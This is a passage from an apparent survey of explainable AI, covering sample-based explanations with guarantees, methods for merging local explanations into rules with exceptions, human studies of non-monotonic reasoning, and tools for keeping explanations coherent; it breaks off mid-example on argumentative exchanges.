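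A feature with more than two values is harder to remove, because consensus requires a reason for every value. In the zoo data, the number of legs can take six values. For consensus to drop it from an animal's full description, the sample must contain six animals of the same class that differ only in their number of legs.

Mencía and colleagues prove that an explanation is certain to survive new data exactly when consensus can derive it. This happens exactly when the sample already contains every instance the explanation covers, with the class the explanation gives. If an explanation covers only sampled instances of the right class, no other instance can contradict it. If it covers an instance u outside the sample, the model might assign u to another class, and adding u to the sample would then refute the explanation. The explanations that are certain to survive are also the only ones guaranteed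 to be true for every classifier that agrees with the sample.

The theorem treats every combination of feature values as possible. If the eight people in the hiking sample were the only possible ones, "no vacation, so no hike" would be just as safe as the longer explanation.

### How long the safe explanations are

An explainer can find consensus explanations by counting instances in the sample. An explanation that leaves out k yes-or-no features covers 2ᵏ instances, and all of them must be in the sample with the right class. Leaving out ten features, for example, requires 1,024 instances that agree on every other feature. With a hundred yes-or-no features and a sample of a million instances, a consensus explanation can leave out at most 19 features, so it must have at least 81 conditions.

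Mencía and colleagues removed duplicate rows from three datasets and computed the smallest consensus explanation of every remaining instance. The datasets contain the zoo animals, positions from a chess endgame, and descriptions of cars that a model sorts into four categories.

| Dataset | Features | Instances | Average size of the smallest explanations | Smallest in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
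| Zoo | 16 | 59 | 14.98 | 14 |
| Chess endgame | 36 | 3,196 | 33.68 | 31 |
| Cars | 6 | 1,728 | 2.10 | 1 |

In the zoo data, the smallest explanations leave out about one feature on average. For 16 of the 59 animals, the only consensus explanation is the animal's full description. The chess sample is more than fifty times larger, but its explanations leave out only about two features of 36.

The explanations of the cars are short because the sample contains all 1,728 possible combinations, so any sufficient reason that holds on the sample is true. When Mencía and colleagues started with 5 per cent of these combinations and added the rest at random, much of the shortening came towards the end. They expect an instance's explanation to shorten faster if the instances added are close to it.

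Consensus explanations are quick to compute. An instance has at most as many of them as there are instances in the sample, and listing them all took 2.13 seconds on average for a chess position and less for an instance from either of the other two datasets.

Explanations that only have to hold on the sample are much shorter. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) tested a method for finding short ones on 35 datasets with between 5 and 1,617 features. The method's explanations had 2.48 conditions on average, close to the smallest possible average of 2.36. Each explanation excluded every sampled instance of another class because the method builds them to do so, but a new instance can still refute them.

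### Explanations that may have to be withdrawn

By the theorem, a sample-based explanation can imply something about unseen inputs only if new data could refute it. A bank that wants to tell customers more than its records contain must therefore be prepared to withdraw some of its explanations. This makes non-monotonic reasoning hard to avoid for sample-based explanations. An explainer can keep its explanations coherent, but new data may still refute those that go beyond the sample.

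The theorem is a worst-case result, though. It covers any classifier that agrees with the sample, including one that follows a simple rule everywhere except on a single unseen instance. Most models are probably less strange, so a reason that goes beyond the sample may still deserve confidence. Mencía and colleagues suggest studying weaker, probabilistic versions of the guarantee, which might allow shorter explanations.

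Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, built a system whose explanations are meant to be revised. They borrow from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science, in which accepting a theory means believing that it fits everything observable and committing to use it, without having to believe that it is literally true. They treat a surrogate model the same way. It must agree with the original model on every observation so far, and its maintainers must revise it when a new observation doesn't fit.

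The method was tested on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. The surrogate consists of rules that give ranges for up to three measurements, such as shell size and weight, and LIME selects which measurements to use for each animal. If a new animal falls outside every rule for its measurements, the system widens an existing rule to include it or adds a new one. If the animal falls under a rule for the wrong class, the system breaks up that rule and redistributes the animals it covered.

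After 4,177 observations, 187 of which had led to a change, the surrogate had 20 rules. Müller and colleagues do not report how many of these changes corrected a wrong class and how many only extended the rules to a new kind of animal. The low total is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a customer would have received an explanation that the system later withdrew.

The system also doesn't guarantee coherence. Rules that use the same measurements never overlap, but a rule about weight and a rule about length can fit the same animal and give different classes. The system avoids contradictions in its own output by first running LIME to find which measurements to look up. Someone who has only the printed rules can't do this, and may face the same problem as the 30-year-old in the loan example.

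Like Amgoud and colleagues, Müller and colleagues recognise that different surrogates can fit the same observations. They propose reducing the number of candidates by making the surrogate account for more than the outputs, for example by also using LIME's feature weights. The choice among the remaining candidates should depend on how useful they are to the people who need explanations. This is a reasonable way to choose between the two zoo trees, though being more useful doesn't make a tree more accurate.

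### Using long explanations to check short ones

Mencía and colleagues accept that their explanations can be large, and describe the size as a tradeoff for the guarantee. They propose using them as a "verification layer" for shorter explanations, not as a replacement for other explanations. For instance, they suggest requiring a short explanation to include every feature that must be in any true explanation of the instance.

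A feature is necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason for that decision must include it. One way to find a necessary feature is to look in a sample for two instances of different classes that differ only in that feature. For example, if two loan applicants differ only in salary and the model accepts one and rejects the other, salary is necessary for both decisions. This method found a necessary feature for only 7 per cent of the animals in the zoo data, compared with 32 per cent of the chess positions and 76 per cent of the cars.

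This check is redundant for many explanations. A reason for the acceptance that left out salary would also fit the rejected applicant, so it would already fail on the sample. Any reason that holds on the sample therefore passes the check. The check can only rule out explanations that allow exceptions, such as anchors, or that come from a different sample.

Mencía and colleagues show that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output. If there are twenty yes-or-no features, an explainer that can query the model can therefore find all the necessary ones with twenty queries. In the hiking example, person 1 has a meeting and no vacation. To find out whether the meeting is necessary, the explainer would query the model about the same person with neither a meeting nor a vacation. The answer would also refute one of the two conflicting explanations, "no vacation, so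 no hike" or "no meeting, so hike".

Even without queries, a long explanation can show how much of a short one is certain. "No vacation, so no hike" applies to eight possible people. The consensus explanation "no vacation and a meeting, so no hike" covers four of them, and no new data can change the prediction for those four. For the four without a meeting, the short explanation is only a guess. An explainer could give person 1 the short explanation and add that it is certain only for people who also have a meeting.

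## Merging local explanations into rules with exceptions

A customer who receives one explanation cannot see how it fits with other customers' explanations. Another approach is to merge the local explanations of many instances into one set of rules for the whole model, and whoever builds the set must resolve the conflicts between them. An early proposal, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), reduced about 600 local rules to about 50, which matched the model's outputs about as often as the full collection did.

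### Joining and cutting rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, developed this idea into a full algorithm. It aims for a small set of rules with high fidelity, which is the share of instances on which the rules and the model give the same output. GLocalX begins with one if-then rule per explained instance, treats each rule as a set of its own, and repeats these steps:

1. It measures how similar the sets are. The similarity of two sets is the number of records that both cover, divided by the number that at least one covers.
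2. It takes the most similar pair and a batch of records (128 in the experiments). Where rules from the two sets cover the same record, it joins rules that agree on the output and cuts rules that disagree.
3. It scores the result with the Bayesian information criterion, which here rewards fidelity and penalises long rules.
4. If the merged set scores at least as well as the original pair, it replaces them. If not, the algorithm tries the next most similar pair, and it stops when no merge helps.

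At the end, GLocalX discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

Joining makes rules broader. If both rules have a condition on the same feature, GLocalX widens the condition to include both ranges. If only one rule has a condition on a feature, GLocalX drops that condition. Cutting leaves the rule with the higher fidelity unchanged and narrows the other rule by removing the first rule's ranges from it.

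Suppose a bank has three local rules:

- salary at least 50K and age at least 30, so accept
- salary at least 40K and savings at least 10K, so accept
- salary below 60K and debt at least 30K, so reject

The last rule explains why the model rejected an applicant who earns 45K and owes 35K. Joining the two acceptance rules gives "salary at least 40K, so accept". The merged rule covers people whom neither original rule covered, such as a 22-year-old who earns 42K and has no savings. It also conflicts with the debt rule for anyone who earns between 40K and 60K and owes at least 30K.

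If the salary rule has the higher fidelity, the cut shrinks the debt rule to "salary below 40K and debt at least 30K, so reject". The merged rules then imply that the model accepts the applicant on 45K who owes 35K, although it rejected them. If the debt rule has the higher fidelity, the cut shrinks the salary rule to "salary at least 60K, so accept". An applicant on 45K with no debt then has no rule, because the cut removes a whole range of salaries, although the original rules conflicted only over applicants in that range who owe at least 30K.

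The cut does not remove every conflict. As published, it appears to trim only features that both rules mention, so it would not change the opening loan example, where one reason concerns age and the other salary. When rules still conflict over an instance, GLocalX uses the most accurate one, and when no rule applies, it predicts the majority class. Setzu and colleagues list six merged rules for a model that predicts reoffending. One predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend, and another predicts that anyone with a short time in prison will. Both rules apply to a man under 45 with four prior offences and a short time in prison.

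The table compares GLocalX on the reoffending data with two methods that learn rules directly from the model's outputs, and with simply pooling all the local rules.

| Method | Neural network: fidelity | Rules | Random forest: fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All local rules pooled | 62.7% | 1,515 | 65.8% | 1,515 |
| GLocalX | 75.9% | 3 | 87.0% | 6 |
| CPAR, a rule learner | 82.1% | 69 | 90.8% | 53 |
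| Decision tree | 78.9% | 1,014 | 90.6% | 452 |

Pooling does badly because rules that are accurate near one instance give wrong predictions elsewhere. Merging corrects much of this, but the direct methods had higher fidelity on these data. The advantage of GLocalX is that it produces only six rules, few enough for a person to read.

Removing rules can raise fidelity. On fraud data from Italy's economics ministry, stricter filtering reduced the set from 48 rules to 16 and raised fidelity from 85.5 to 87.3 per cent. Setzu and colleagues suggest that some poor rules had stayed in the larger set because they did well on a single batch. But filtering down to nine rules lowered fidelity to 80.6 per cent.

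### Defaults with exceptions

The bank's three rules can be combined without cutting any of them. The bank could accept everyone who earns at least 40K, except people who earn less than 60K and owe at least 30K. The first part is a default, and the exception blocks it only where the two overlap.

| Applicant | Cut, salary rule kept whole | Cut, debt rule kept whole | Default with exception |
|---|---|---|---|
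| Earns 45K, owes 35K | accept | reject | reject |
| Earns 45K, owes nothing | accept | no rule | accept |
| Earns 70K, owes 35K | accept | accept | accept |
| Earns 30K, owes 35K | reject | reject | reject |

Neither rule is narrower than the other, so specificity could not have settled this conflict. Someone had to decide that debt overrides salary.

Reasoning with such rules is non-monotonic because learning that an applicant has a debt of 35K can cancel the conclusion that the model accepts them on an income of 45K. Logic programs support this kind of reasoning through negation as failure, which treats a statement as false unless the program can prove it. The program therefore assumes that an applicant is not an exception until its facts prove otherwise, so a missing debt record has the same effect as having no debt.

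In *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, Shakerin and Gupta (2018) learn defaults and exceptions from local explanations. They run LIME on every record and keep only the features it lists as important for that record. A second algorithm, FOLD, then looks for rules that separate the records the model puts in a class from the rest.

FOLD starts with a rule that covers everything and adds the condition that best separates the two groups. When no further condition helps but the rule still covers some wrong records, FOLD swaps the groups and learns a rule for those records, which becomes an exception. It can repeat the swap to find exceptions to exceptions. If it finds no pattern, it treats the leftover records as noise and lists them one by one.

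In a small example, Tweety and Et are birds that fly, Kitty is a cat, and Polly is a penguin. FOLD first learns that birds fly. This rule wrongly covers Polly, and adding a condition doesn't improve it, so FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples and learns "penguin" as the exception. The method learned from a model of heart disease that chest pain of the asymptomatic type indicates disease unless no major vessels are narrowed.

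Shakerin and Gupta compared their method with ALEPH, an established rule learner, on ten datasets. Their rules averaged 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for ALEPH on the original data and 87 per cent on the data filtered by LIME. Their method produced fewer rules on eight of the ten datasets. The paper doesn't state whether "accuracy" means agreement with the true labels or with the model, and only agreement with the model would measure fidelity.

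The filtering can also remove a fact from a patient's record if LIME gave it low importance. An exception may then fail to apply to a patient who meets its condition. Applying the printed rules to the full medical record could therefore give a different answer from applying them to the filtered one.

The choice of local explainer also affects the rules. Shakerin and Gupta's *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (2019) uses SHAP instead of LIME. *CFIRE* (2025), which builds rules from sets of features that often occur together in explanations, notes that explainers give different explanations of the same prediction. An error shared by the explanations remains after merging, even if merging settles the conflicts between them.

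### Rules with no counterexample in the data

*Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) keeps a separate rule for each person but checks it against the whole dataset. A rule is "globally consistent" if the model gave the same prediction for every past case the rule covers. For example, in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the method, the model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people in the dataset who have an external risk estimate below 63 and use more than 73 per cent of their available credit.

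Rudin and Shaposhnik find such rules by solving a set-cover problem. Each condition that is true of the applicant excludes some of the people who received a different prediction, and the task is to exclude all of them with as few conditions as possible. This takes seconds on the credit data.

"Global" here refers only to the dataset, so two globally consistent rules can still conflict on new cases, as can other reasons checked only on a sample. Suppose "no late payment in seven years, so low risk" is also globally consistent. No past customer fits both rules, but a new customer could fit both by having a low risk estimate, using most of their credit and having no late payments in seven years.

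A rule worded "for all 700 people" describes past predictions, so it stays true whatever the model predicts for the next customer. The two rules conflict only when a reader applies both to someone new. But customers will probably do this, since each wants to know what the rule means for their own application.

### Measuring a generalisation

People also merge local explanations informally, by reading a few and drawing a general conclusion. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) tested how well this works, using a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and SHAP weights for every word. In one review, "memorable" had a weight of 0.48 and "for" had a weight of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model gives strongly positive words a high weight and ignores common words like "for".

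Zhou and colleagues turned this conclusion into rules they could check. The first was that every word at least as positive as "memorable" has a weight of 0.48 or more. It applied to 1.6 per cent of the words in the data and was correct for only 3.1 per cent of those. The rule had to allow any weight from −0.01 to 1 to be correct about 90 per cent of the time, so the reader learns little more from it than that the weight is rarely negative. The second rule, that common words have weights between −0.05 and 0.05, was correct 64 per cent of the time.

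They propose three measures for such rules. Coverage is the share of words that a rule applies to, validity is how often it is correct, and sharpness is how narrow its predicted range is compared with the weights that actually occur. Sharpness matters because making a rule vaguer can easily raise its validity. When two rules overlap, the person writing them can give one precedence, such as by ranking a rule for positive adjectives above one for all positive words, with a catch-all rule at the bottom. This has the same structure as a default with exceptions. However, the measures only compare rules with the SHAP weights, so a perfectly valid rule could still be wrong about the model if the weights are unfaithful.

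### Language models as judges, and papers in a citation network

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) merges local explanations of language models' judgements about whether a prompt is harmful. One judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. The local explanation was that the question is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". A second language model suggests these concepts, and a verifier keeps only those supported by words that LIME identified as important.

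The merging method, GloVE, groups similar concepts and asks a language model for labels that could replace each group. A separate program picks the label implied by the most concepts in the group. The final rules have the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". Such a rule applies only if A is present together with at least one of B and C. It looks like a default with exceptions but differs from one, because an exception would stop the rule from applying.

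Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, which builds a decision tree from important words, on two judges and seven datasets. For the judge Granite Guardian, fidelity averaged 85 per cent for GloVE and 52 per cent for GELPE. For LlamaGuard, it averaged 78 per cent for GloVE and 80 per cent for GELPE. The 80 per cent overstates how well GELPE did, because on three of the datasets it had a very low F1, a score that drops when rules miss most cases of the class being detected.

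Higher fidelity did not clearly help people predict a judge's decisions. Eighteen participants each saw rules from one of the two methods and predicted the decision on ten prompts. Participants shown GloVE's rules were right 60 per cent of the time and those shown GELPE's 58 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. Gajcin and colleagues report that participants struggled to understand the rules. On this dataset, the rules also matched Granite Guardian on only 74 per cent of prompts and LlamaGuard on 60 per cent.

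Merging can also start from explanations with a formal guarantee. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, study a model that assigns scientific papers to topics using the words in each paper and in papers up to two citation links away. For each paper, they compute a minimal set of these words that fixes the topic even if any of the other words are deleted. They then replace the identity of each neighbouring paper with its distance, so a condition becomes "this word, one link away, is part of the explanation". They train a decision tree to predict the model's output from these conditions, and each branch becomes a rule. The rules cannot conflict because the branches of a tree never overlap.

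The table compares the results with those of LogicXGNN, an earlier rule-based method, on three citation networks.

| Network | New method: fidelity | Rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

These are large improvements, but the conditions refer to a paper's explanation and not just to its words. Applying a rule to a new paper requires running the model and computing the explanation, which depends on the topic the model chose. The tree's inputs therefore contain clues about the answer it has to predict. The 77 rules summarise the explanations on Cora well, but the fidelity figures don't measure whether a reader could use the rules to predict the topic of a new paper. Cavalcante and Rocha note that the merged rules lose the guarantee that the individual explanations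 had.

### When the merged rules are wrong about the person asking

Fidelity is an average, but someone who asks about a decision cares about one instance. A fidelity of 90.7 per cent means the rules give the wrong topic for about one paper in eleven. In the bank example, if the cut keeps the salary rule whole, the applicant on 45K who owes 35K will read that people with their salary are accepted. The merged rules omit the reason for the rejection, which the local rule included. Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that a merged explanation can be less accurate for an instance than the local one.

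Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define a global score in a way that makes the averaging explicit. For a set of features K and an instance x, the local score is the probability that a random instance z with the same values for K gets the same output:

P(f(z) = f(x) | z and x agree on K)

The global score is the average of this over random instances x. Suppose salary alone determines the output for 90 per cent of applicants but gives the right output only half the time for the other 10 per cent. Salary's global score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 per cent. A bank that published only this figure would hide that salary explains almost nothing about one applicant in ten.

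Global scores have a computational advantage. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that, for decision trees, an explainer can quickly find a set of features that reaches a target score on average but would miss it if any feature were removed. Finding such a set for a single instance is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless P equals NP.

The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across people. GLocalX trims the rule with the lower fidelity and discards the weakest rules at the end, so people whose decisions depend on an unusual combination of features are more likely to lose the rule that explained those decisions. Reporting fidelity separately for rejected applicants, or for each rule, would show some of this unevenness.

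An operator can catch many of these errors before the customer does, because it already has the model's output. If the merged rules imply a different output, the operator can give the local explanation instead and describe it as an exception to the general rules. This keeps the general rules short without misleading the person asking. But if the operator has to do this often, the general rules don't predict much of the model's behavior.

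The check also misses cases where the merged rules give the right output for the wrong reason. A 35-year-old on 55K fits both "salary at least 50K and age at least 30" and the merged rule "salary at least 40K", and both correctly imply acceptance. If the model does use age, the merged rule omits part of the real reason, and a 25-year-old colleague on the same salary may apply, wrongly expecting to be accepted.

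## How people revise explanations, and tools that help them

Rules with exceptions work only if readers stop expecting the rule's output where an exception applies and keep expecting it everywhere else. Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way, but with everyday statements rather than explanations of a model.

### Withdrawing a valid conclusion

Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, told participants that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. Almost all concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added that the student will study late if the library stays open, only 38 per cent accepted the conclusion, according to *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. In classical logic the conclusion still follows. The added statement does not say that the library is closed, but it makes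 people think of a way the plan could fail.

People who are instead told that the student will also study late if she has an exam still conclude that she will study late, although this statement has the same grammatical form as the one about the library. They take the exam as a second reason to study, but the open library as a condition that must also hold. Neth and Beller (1999) replicated Byrne's effect in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, and Ragni, Eichhorn and Kern-Isberner (2016) note in *Simulating Human Inferences in the Light of New Information* that many other studies have replicated it too.

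Readers of a model's explanations have to make the same distinction. Suppose a bank accepts one applicant "because salary is at least 50K" and another "because debt is below 10K". If these are sufficient reasons, either is enough on its own. But a reader may take low debt to be a further condition, like the open library, and wrongly stop expecting the bank to accept someone who earns 60K and owes 20K. Specificity can't correct this mistake, because the two rules never imply different outputs and so don't conflict. The bank could prevent it by adding that either reason is enough.

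### Tests of cautious monotonicity and cut

People clearly withdraw conclusions, but the non-monotonic account also requires that they follow certain rules when they do. Under cautious monotonicity, confirming one expectation should not remove another, and under cut, it should not add a new one. Both rules belong to System P, which Kraus and colleagues proposed as the minimum for sensible non-monotonic reasoning.

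In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste tested most of System P on 88 first-year psychology students in Toulouse. They asked the students to imagine people picked at random from a phone book and to mark on a line how possible various combinations were, such as being a lawyer with a large income and being a lawyer without one. A student who rated the first combination as more possible than the second counted as accepting the rule that lawyers normally have large incomes.

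Cautious monotonicity predicts that students who accept that lawyers normally have large incomes, and that lawyers normally don't dye their hair red, should also accept that lawyers with large incomes normally don't dye their hair red. Of the 63 students who accepted both premises, 59 accepted the conclusion. But so did 18 of the 25 who rejected at least one premise, perhaps because they thought that few people of any kind dye their hair red. The association between accepting the premises and accepting the conclusion was statistically significant but modest, at about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The data also supported Cut and the other patterns with enough data to test.

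The group's journal paper, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* (2002), supported cautious monotonicity again, but cut held for only one of the two topics used to test it. *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies* (2005) partly removed the hair-colour problem by describing invented life forms in the Arctic Ocean, which participants could know little about. It tested thirteen patterns and again supported System P.

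Kuhnmünch and Ragni (2014), in *Can Formal Non-monotonic Systems Properly Describe Human Reasoning?*, got a different result. They gave 26 students in Freiburg statements about coloured shapes made in a factory, such as "The circular figures are normally green", and asked whether any conclusion applied with certainty. Participants had to put together their own conclusion or answer that there was none. Only 58 per cent of the answers agreed with the formal systems, and significantly more answers went against cautious monotonicity than followed it.

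Several features of the task could have lowered the score. Finding a conclusion is harder than judging one, and the words "with certainty" may have discouraged people from giving conclusions containing "normally". The sample was also small. Still, the result is a reason for caution about explanations that use unfamiliar features, because the earlier support came from tasks in which people judged combinations rather than working out what followed.

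Nearly half the participants also chained defaults, which are rules that allow exceptions. They reasoned that if circular figures are normally green and green figures are normally checkered, then circular figures are normally checkered. This is unsafe because the circular figures may be among the green ones that are not checkered. Twenty of the 26 participants thought that "not normally green" meant the same as "normally not green". A customer who reads that a bank does not normally accept people with large debts could therefore conclude that it normally rejects them, when it might accept half.

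### When new information contradicts a belief

Cautious monotonicity concerns expectations that turn out to be right, but conflicts between explanations usually come from surprises. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) studied such surprises in three experiments in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*. A typical problem began with a general rule (people who are worried find it difficult to concentrate) and a fact (a particular person is worried). Participants then learned that this person was concentrating well. Giving up either the rule or the fact would remove the contradiction. Harder problems had two rules, and the new information conflicted with one or both of them.

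In the first experiment, 62 people each explained nine such contradictions. Of the 499 explanations that the researchers could classify, 83 per cent changed or rejected a rule, for instance by suggesting that some people cope well with worry. The other 17 per cent rejected a fact, as in "perhaps this person isn't worried". In the second experiment, 60 other people received an explanation that changed or rejected a rule, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and described how they would revise the original statements. Of the 483 revisions that the researchers could classify, 86 per cent changed a rule or more than two statements.

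Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions "non-minimal", reasoning that a rule contains more information than a single fact. By this standard, even adding one narrow exception to a rule is non-minimal. The percentages therefore combine people who did just what specificity requires with people who threw out the whole rule.

In the third experiment, with another 60 people, the researchers replaced each general rule with four statements about specific cases, so they could count how many statements each participant changed.

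| Problem | Changes needed for consistency | Average changes made | Revisions that went beyond what was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two rules, conflict with one | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two rules, conflict with both | at most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

Applying specificity would have changed only the cases that the new information contradicted. Most participants changed other cases too, which is not necessarily a mistake, because the explanation gave them a reason to doubt statements that nothing had contradicted. If Ann can concentrate because she copes well with worry, then Ben, who is also worried, may cope well too.

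Users who reason like this will not treat an exception the way the formal account assumes. In the earlier example, a user had the rule "f > 0, so 1" and then received the exception "f > 10 and g > 3, so 0". Under specificity, the user still expects 1 for (20, 0), but people like these participants might start to doubt that too. They would be wrong if the exception is complete but right to hesitate if there are more exceptions to come, and they can't tell which from the two rules alone. An explainer could help by also giving a nearby input for which the broad rule still holds.

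### Contradictions and trust

None of these experiments involved an AI system, so they don't measure how users react when one gives contradictory explanations. Those users can blame the source, which Vasileiou and colleagues' participants could not do. Paulino-Passos and Toni warn that users may lose confidence in the whole system, or suspect that its explanations are unfaithful or even malicious. This is plausible, but they had no measurements to support it.

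An experiment would need to measure users' trust in a system separately from how well they predict its decisions, because one can rise while the other falls. Someone who notices that "age at most 45, so accept" conflicts with "salary at most 50K, so reject" may trust the bank's system less but predict it better, because they no longer rely on a false rule. A neat exception could restore trust without improving predictions. The belief-revision results also suggest checking whether one exception makes users give up correct expectations about inputs that the exception doesn't cover.

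### Keeping to earlier explanations

Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, start from how people treat each other's explanations. Someone who chooses a meal "because I prefer sausages to poultry" leads others to expect the same preference at the next meal, and owes an explanation if they then order chicken. Dix and colleagues want AI systems to meet the same standard. They propose four strategies that all use past explanations. The system can highlight a conflict or explain it, which requires it to record its decisions and explanations and detect when a new decision seems inconsistent with them. The other two strategies, "constrain" and "ensure", aim to make new decisions agree with earlier explanations.

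| Strategy | What the system does about a conflict | Can it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Points out that the new case differs from the earlier one | No |
| Explain | Also gives a reason for the difference | No |
| Constrain | Adjusts the model to agree with the earlier explanation | Yes |
| Ensure | Applies the earlier explanation as a rule to similar inputs, in place of the model | Yes |

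Suppose a bank's model accepts an applicant who earns 45K and has no debt, with the explanation "because salary is at least 40K". It rejects a second applicant who also earns 45K but owes 35K. To explain the difference, the system can show a limit of the earlier explanation by searching its training data for someone between the two whose outcome that explanation gets wrong, such as a person who earned 45K, owed 30K and did not get a loan.

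A reason found after the event can remove a contradiction without convincing anyone. Kampik and Gabbay, in *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions*, give the example of the football manager José Mourinho, who once said he would never join Tottenham because he loved the fans of its rival Chelsea too much. When he did join Tottenham, a journalist asked what had changed. Mourinho replied that he had said it before Chelsea sacked him, and he and the journalists laughed. A training example is better evidence than such an excuse, because it existed before anyone noticed the conflict. However, a system that searches a large dataset for a suitable example may find one that had little influence on the model.

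The last two strategies make the explanation true by changing what the system does. Under "constrain", the bank could generate artificial applicants similar to the first one, label them all "accept", and retrain the model on them. Under "ensure", the system stores each explanation as a patch, made up of a rule and the region around the original input where the rule applies. If a new input falls within a stored patch's region, the system uses that patch's rule for both the decision and the explanation. Otherwise, it runs the model and stores the result as a new patch.

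With patches, the decision on the second applicant can depend on who applied first, just as the order of cases could affect the rulings of the court that heard Ann's bicycle case before Ben's. If the first applicant's patch already exists and includes people with debts, the system accepts the second applicant. If the second applicant had applied first, there would have been no patch yet and the model would have rejected them.

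The size of a patch is therefore critical, and one of the methods that Dix and colleagues suggest for setting it could make this problem worse. They propose measuring how close two inputs are by

d(X, Y) = Σ w_f (X_f − Y_f)²,

where the sum runs over the features f and w_f is the feature's importance in the explanation. The first applicant's explanation mentions salary but not debt, so debt would get little or no weight. Someone who earns 45K and owes 35K would then count as very close to someone who earns 45K and owes nothing. An explanation that omits an important feature would get a patch that ignores that feature too.

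Dix and colleagues point out that patches can also overlap and imply different decisions, in which case the system needs a further rule to choose between them. This is the same conflict that arises between local explanations, but it now affects decisions as well. Patches can also stay in place when the model changes, which keeps old explanations valid but may preserve a mistake that the bank retrained the model to correct.

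Highlighting a conflict is the least ambitious strategy, but it has none of these side effects. Dix and colleagues suggest, without evidence from tests on people, that it may help users keep their confidence in a system.

### Queries that relate two instances

A user can ask directly how two decisions fit together, without waiting for a contradiction. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool for this. It works on a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate for it. The user describes one or more instances, fully or partly, and adds conditions that connect them. The tool translates the tree and the conditions into linear equations and inequalities and works out which instances satisfy them all.

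In one of their examples, a decision tree with a single test puts an instance in class 0 if x₁ + x₂ < 5 and in class 1 otherwise. The user enters an instance with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, which the tree puts in class 0. The user then asks for a second instance in class 1 with the same x₁, perhaps because x₁ is something an applicant cannot change. The second instance must satisfy x₁ = 2 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5, so the answer is x₂ ≥ 3. If the user asks for the closest such instance, the answer is (2, 3).

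The same method can show when an explanation goes out of date. Suppose a retrained tree has the test x₁ + x₂ < 6. The user asks for a second instance that both trees put in class 1, and the answer becomes x₂ ≥ 4. Anyone who raised x₂ to 3.5 based on the old explanation would no longer get the expected result.

State and colleagues found a small gap of this kind when they trained two trees, each on half of a census dataset, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, the first tree's prediction changed to "more than $50,000" when capital gains rose above 5,095.5, and the second tree's changed when they rose above 5,119. A capital gain of 5,100 would change only the first tree's prediction.

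REASONX keeps every condition until the user retracts it. Each new condition can only narrow the set of instances that satisfy the query, so whatever was true of all of them stays true. Adding conditions is therefore monotonic, and the user carries out the non-monotonic step by hand when retracting one. If the conditions conflict, the tool correctly replies "No answer", but it doesn't identify which condition to give up. In one demonstration, a user who keeps the second feature fixed can reach the other class by changing the first. The user then retracts that condition, fixes the first feature instead, and gets no answer, because no value of the second feature changes the class.

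REASONX takes its rules from a single tree, so they cannot contradict one another, but if the tree is a surrogate, they may be false of the original model. On the census data, a surrogate tree of depth three matched a boosted-tree model on 92 per cent of held-out records. When State and colleagues required 95 per cent confidence, REASONX gave a rule for 70 of 100 test instances, while Anchors gave one for all 100. The rules REASONX did give were more precise (98 per cent against 93 per cent) and applied to more instances.

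State and colleagues tested the tool with demonstrations and comparisons like this one, and left user studies for future work. Such studies would be especially useful because users have to know which question to ask. The current interface is meant for developers and requires short pieces of Python code, so a rejected applicant would need somebody else to write the queries.

### Arguing with the system

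Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, let users challenge a decision by giving their own reasons, which patches and queries do not allow. They treat an explanation as a discussion in which both the system's and the user's views of the decision may change. Each side has a private graph of arguments for and against the decision. Every argument starts with a score between 0 and 1, which other arguments can raise by supporting it or lower by attacking it. A side's stance is positive if its final score for the decision is above 0.5 and negative if it is below 0.5. The two sides are in conflict when their stances differ.

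For example, a system is choosing whether to recommend a film. The starting scores below come from one of Rago and colleagues' examples, but the film is invented.

- The recommendation starts at 0.7.
- "The acting is poor" counts against it and starts at 0.8.
- "Critics disliked the lead actor" supports the complaint about the acting and has a score of 0.6.
- "The plot is good" counts in favour of the recommendation and has a score of 0.4.

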